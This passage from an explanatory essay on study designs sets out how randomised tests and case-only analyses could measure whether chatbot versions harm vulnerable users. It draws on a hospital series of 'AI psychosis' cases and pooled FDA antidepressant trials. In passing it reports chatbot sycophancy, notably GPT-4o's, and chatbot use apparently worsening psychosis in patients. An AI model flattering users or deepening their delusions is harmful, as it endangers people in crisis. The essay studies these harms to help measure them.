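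*Causal Inference with Case-Only Studies in Injury Epidemiology Research* (Rundle, Bader and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this mistake with records of pedestrians killed by cars in the United States. Alcohol was involved in 28% of deaths among those aged 16 to 20 and 51% among those aged 50 to 59. Drinking habits differ by age, so this gap may only reflect who drinks, but a case-only analysis would suggest that drinking increases the risk of death more for the older group. Rundle and colleagues examined eight published studies that used this design and judged that the necessary independence was unlikely to hold in six.

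If a company knows how many vulnerable and other users chose each version, it can calculate the risks directly, which corrects part of the problem. But if the sickest vulnerable users prefer B, B's vulnerable users will still fare worse for reasons unrelated to B. Random assignment prevents both problems. A company can still give a new version to a larger share of paying subscribers than of free users, as long as it assigns the version at random within each group and researchers analyse the two groups separately before combining the results.

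Automatic switching between models can undo the randomisation. OpenAI has redirected sensitive conversations to safer models, so the model that answers can depend on the user's state of mind. If researchers grouped people by the model that answered, they would wrongly link most of the crises to the safer model. They should instead group people by the version the company originally assigned them.

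Uneven detection of harm distorts the ratio only when the relative difference in detection between vulnerable users and others is not the same for both versions. If researchers detect half of the harm to vulnerable users and a quarter of the harm to others with both versions, these shares cancel. Detecting more harm with B than with A also cancels if the difference is proportionally the same for both groups. But suppose B keeps distressed people talking, and researchers find harm by reading transcripts. They might then detect 90% of the harm to B's vulnerable users and 50% in the other three combinations of user group and version. If the two versions were equally harmful, the ratio would be 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 instead of 1.

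False alarms usually make the ratio too small. If a judge wrongly counts 20 vulnerable users of each version as harmed, the ratio in the example falls from 6 to 80/30, or 2.7.

The method also works less well for common harms. *Case-only analysis in small studies of predictive biomarkers* (Hauptmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on simulated breast cancer trials. When few patients relapsed or died, it performed almost as well as analysing everyone. In trials with 600 patients and about 102 relapses or deaths, where the treatment effect was twice as strong in one group, the method detected the difference 24% of the time, compared with 27% for the full analysis. But when a trait greatly increased the risk, so that 20% to 55% of patients relapsed or died, the estimated interaction was wrong by up to 50%.

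This happens because people who have already been harmed can't become new cases. Suppose B makes vulnerable users six times as likely to be harmed each week, and 40% of vulnerable users are eventually harmed with A. About 95% would be harmed with B, so the ratio of cases would be only 2.4. In the main example, at most 3% of any group is harmed, so this hardly matters. People who leave the study early can also cause bias, for example if vulnerable users quit A just before they become ill and nobody learns what happened to them.

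### The hospital case series

Hospital records can confirm that someone became ill, which chat transcripts usually can't. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The study looked for mentions of AI in notes from December 2022 to April 2026 and kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder.

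Bergson and colleagues found 28 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. Another 17 had used AI in a neutral way, such as to find recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. In the first group, 17 patients (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the neutral users and 29% of those with no recorded use. They suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be particularly vulnerable.

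The 61% figure doesn't establish on its own that early psychosis makes a difference. If 61% of all the chatbot users among these patients were in their first episode, we would expect the same figure even if early psychosis made no difference. The hospital doesn't know that share because it has no record of which patients used chatbots.

The neutral group is an imperfect substitute because it has only 17 people and includes only patients whose harmless use a clinician happened to write down. A patient has one first episode but may make dozens of later visits, so a passing remark about recipes is more likely to appear in the notes from a later visit. Clinicians may also ask more questions when someone becomes psychotic for the first time, because they are looking for a cause. Either effect could widen the gap between 61% and 18%.

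Most of these "first episode" patients had been treated for psychiatric problems before. Of the 28, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

The series shows even less about differences between models. Clinicians named ChatGPT in 15 of the 28 cases, but without knowing how many patients used each product, nobody can say whether ChatGPT was riskier than the others. The notes on 24 cases (86%) were written after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, although that period makes up only about 57% of the study. Over the same years, more people began using chatbots and more clinicians learned to ask about them. Bergson and colleagues note that GPT-4o was known to be sycophantic but say their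 design can't show that it caused the increase.

A case-only analysis would not solve this, because the patients chose their own chatbots. It would also be very imprecise. Even if the company had assigned two versions at random and the 28 cases were spread evenly over the four groups, the confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 4.4.

Bergson and colleagues calculate that the 28 patients are 0.013% of those who received mental health care. They say this "converges" with OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, but the two numbers measure different things. Their figure is the share of patients, over more than three years, whose notes link worsening psychosis to a chatbot, while OpenAI's is the share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week, whatever the cause.

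Researchers disagree about what such low counts mean. According to the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients after reading news stories about AI psychosis, but it never came. In Denmark, Søren Dinesen Østergaard's team searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found several who seemed to get worse after using chatbots, Neuroscience News reports. In PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, Østergaard calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg" because doctors there do not routinely ask about chatbots. Low counts could mean either that such cases are rare or that doctors miss them, and asking every patient the same questions would help show which is true.

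Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The logs could show whether symptoms began before or after the conversations that seem to have encouraged them. To estimate risk, researchers would also need data on similar people who used the same chatbots and stayed well.

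### What pooling antidepressant trials revealed

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem. In 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) analysed trials in children and adolescents and found that antidepressants roughly doubled the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The agency's advisers asked whether the same was true of adults. No single trial could answer this, so the FDA asked eight companies for participant-level data from all their placebo-controlled trials of antidepressants in adults.

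*Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009) combined data from 372 trials, which had 99,231 participants in total. Only eight participants died by suicide, too few to show whether the drugs affected the risk of suicide, so the main outcome was suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The table shows the results for the 77,207 participants in trials for psychiatric conditions.

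| Age | Cases with drug | Cases with placebo | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Extra cases per 1,000 with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 64 of 4,780 | 21 of 2,621 | 1.62 (0.97 to 2.71) | 5.3 |
| 25 to 64 | 238 of 41,331 | 152 of 22,126 | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.98) | −1.5 |
| 65 and over | 12 of 3,907 | 24 of 2,397 | 0.37 (0.18 to 0.76) | −6.3 |
| All ages | 314 of 50,043 | 197 of 27,164 | 0.83 (0.69 to 1.00) | −1.3 |

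On average, the drugs seem to reduce the risk slightly. But the estimated effect is harmful for people under 25 and protective for older people, so this looks like a crossover interaction. For suicidal behaviour, excluding cases of suicidal thoughts alone, the odds ratio in the youngest group was 2.30 (interval 1.04 to 5.09). Stone and colleagues point out that the overall result depends on the ages of the trial participants, and would probably have looked worse if more of them had been young.

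The researchers had to pool the trials because each had so few cases. Across 295 psychiatric trials, only 85 people under 25 had suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The researchers planned to test all adults first and then the youngest adults, because the earlier analysis had found a risk in children and adolescents. This avoided a broad search for vulnerable groups.

These data also allow a check of the case-only design, since the trials assigned treatment at random. Among the 511 cases, 64 people under 25 took the drug and 21 took placebo, compared with 250 and 176 older people. The case-only ratio is

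(64 × 176) / (21 × 250) = 2.15,

with a 95% interval of 1.26 to 3.64. Stone and colleagues' analysis of all 77,207 participants gave 2.05, with an interval of 1.26 to 3.34. Someone who knew only the ages and treatments of the 511 cases would have reached almost the same conclusion.

In 2006, the FDA's advisers recommended extending the warning on antidepressants to young adults, and the agency changed the labels. The warning was still in place in 2024 (Eugene, 2024, *Country-specific psychopharmacological risk of reporting suicidality comparing 38 antidepressants and lithium*).

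Most trials in the analysis lasted only 8 to 10 weeks and were very unlikely to include the people at highest risk of suicide. According to HealthDay, John Geddes, a psychiatrist at Oxford, objected that the analysis relied too much on trials sponsored by drug companies. The companies also arranged for raters to classify suicidal events, although the raters did not know who had taken the drug.

It is also only a partial precedent for comparing chatbots, because the trials compared drugs with placebo. The result therefore corresponds to an interaction between the person and AI use. Stone and colleagues found little evidence that the overall effect differed between drugs. An interaction between age and the specific drug, which would correspond to one between a user's trait and the specific model, would be harder to detect because each drug accounts for only some of the cases.

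### What AI companies would need to share

An equivalent analysis of chatbots would require companies to share data that correspond to what the FDA collected.

| What the FDA collected | Equivalent for chatbots |
|---|---|
| All eligible trials, including unpublished ones | All randomised tests of chatbot versions, including versions the company never released |
| Whether each participant was assigned drug or placebo | Which version the company assigned to each user |
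| Each participant's age | Age and other traits, recorded before the test began |
| Suicidal events, classified by raters who did not know the treatment | Harms, rated under one definition by judges who do not know the version |
| Numbers of participants by age and treatment | Numbers of users by trait and version |

The first row matters because a company could otherwise share only its reassuring tests. Drug companies had to list every trial they knew of and justify leaving any out. The FDA could check these lists because US law requires it to review most company-sponsored drug trials before they start. Most of the trials in the FDA's analysis were unpublished, and the published ones seldom mentioned suicidality. A regulator of chatbots would need a similar register of tests.

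Researchers would also have to decide which tests to combine. Drug and placebo mean roughly the same thing in every trial, but one chatbot test may change the length of replies while another changes how readily the model agrees with users. An average over both would be hard to interpret. Pooling tests that changed the same feature, such as sycophancy, would be more informative.

Current company reports are much less detailed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) states that an update reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. Readers can't tell from that range whether the update helped people with a history of psychosis as much as other people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates in its tests don't represent ordinary use, because the company chose difficult cases. Sharma and colleagues published their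 rating instructions, so other companies could at least measure the same risks in the same way.

Users' traits are the hardest data to share. Trials routinely record participants' ages, but a chatbot company usually has no reliable record of a user's psychiatric history, and many users would not want it to have one. The company could infer vulnerability from past conversations, but that would mean creating sensitive labels for millions of people who never asked for them. If it did this, it should use only conversations from before the random assignment, and a separate judge should rate later harm without seeing the labels. This would avoid the main problems with rating both vulnerability and harm from one transcript. The company would also have to keep the earlier conversations long enough to use them. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues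 had to study trends using conversations that users had rated.

With the case-only design, researchers need less sensitive information. In the worked example, a hospital could ask the 168 harmed people for permission to link their medical records to their chatbot accounts. The hospital would know which of them had a history of psychosis, and the company would know which version each person had used. A trusted third party could combine the two sets of records and release only the four counts, so the company would not learn anyone's diagnosis and the hospital would not see anyone's conversations. If some counts were small enough to risk identifying people, the third party could combine counts from several hospitals or companies before publishing them.

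This would still depend on people agreeing to take part. If vulnerable people harmed by version B were especially reluctant to link their records, perhaps because they had become suspicious of hospitals and technology companies, the analysis would miss the cases it was designed to find. If half of those 60 people were missing, the ratio would fall from 6 to 3.
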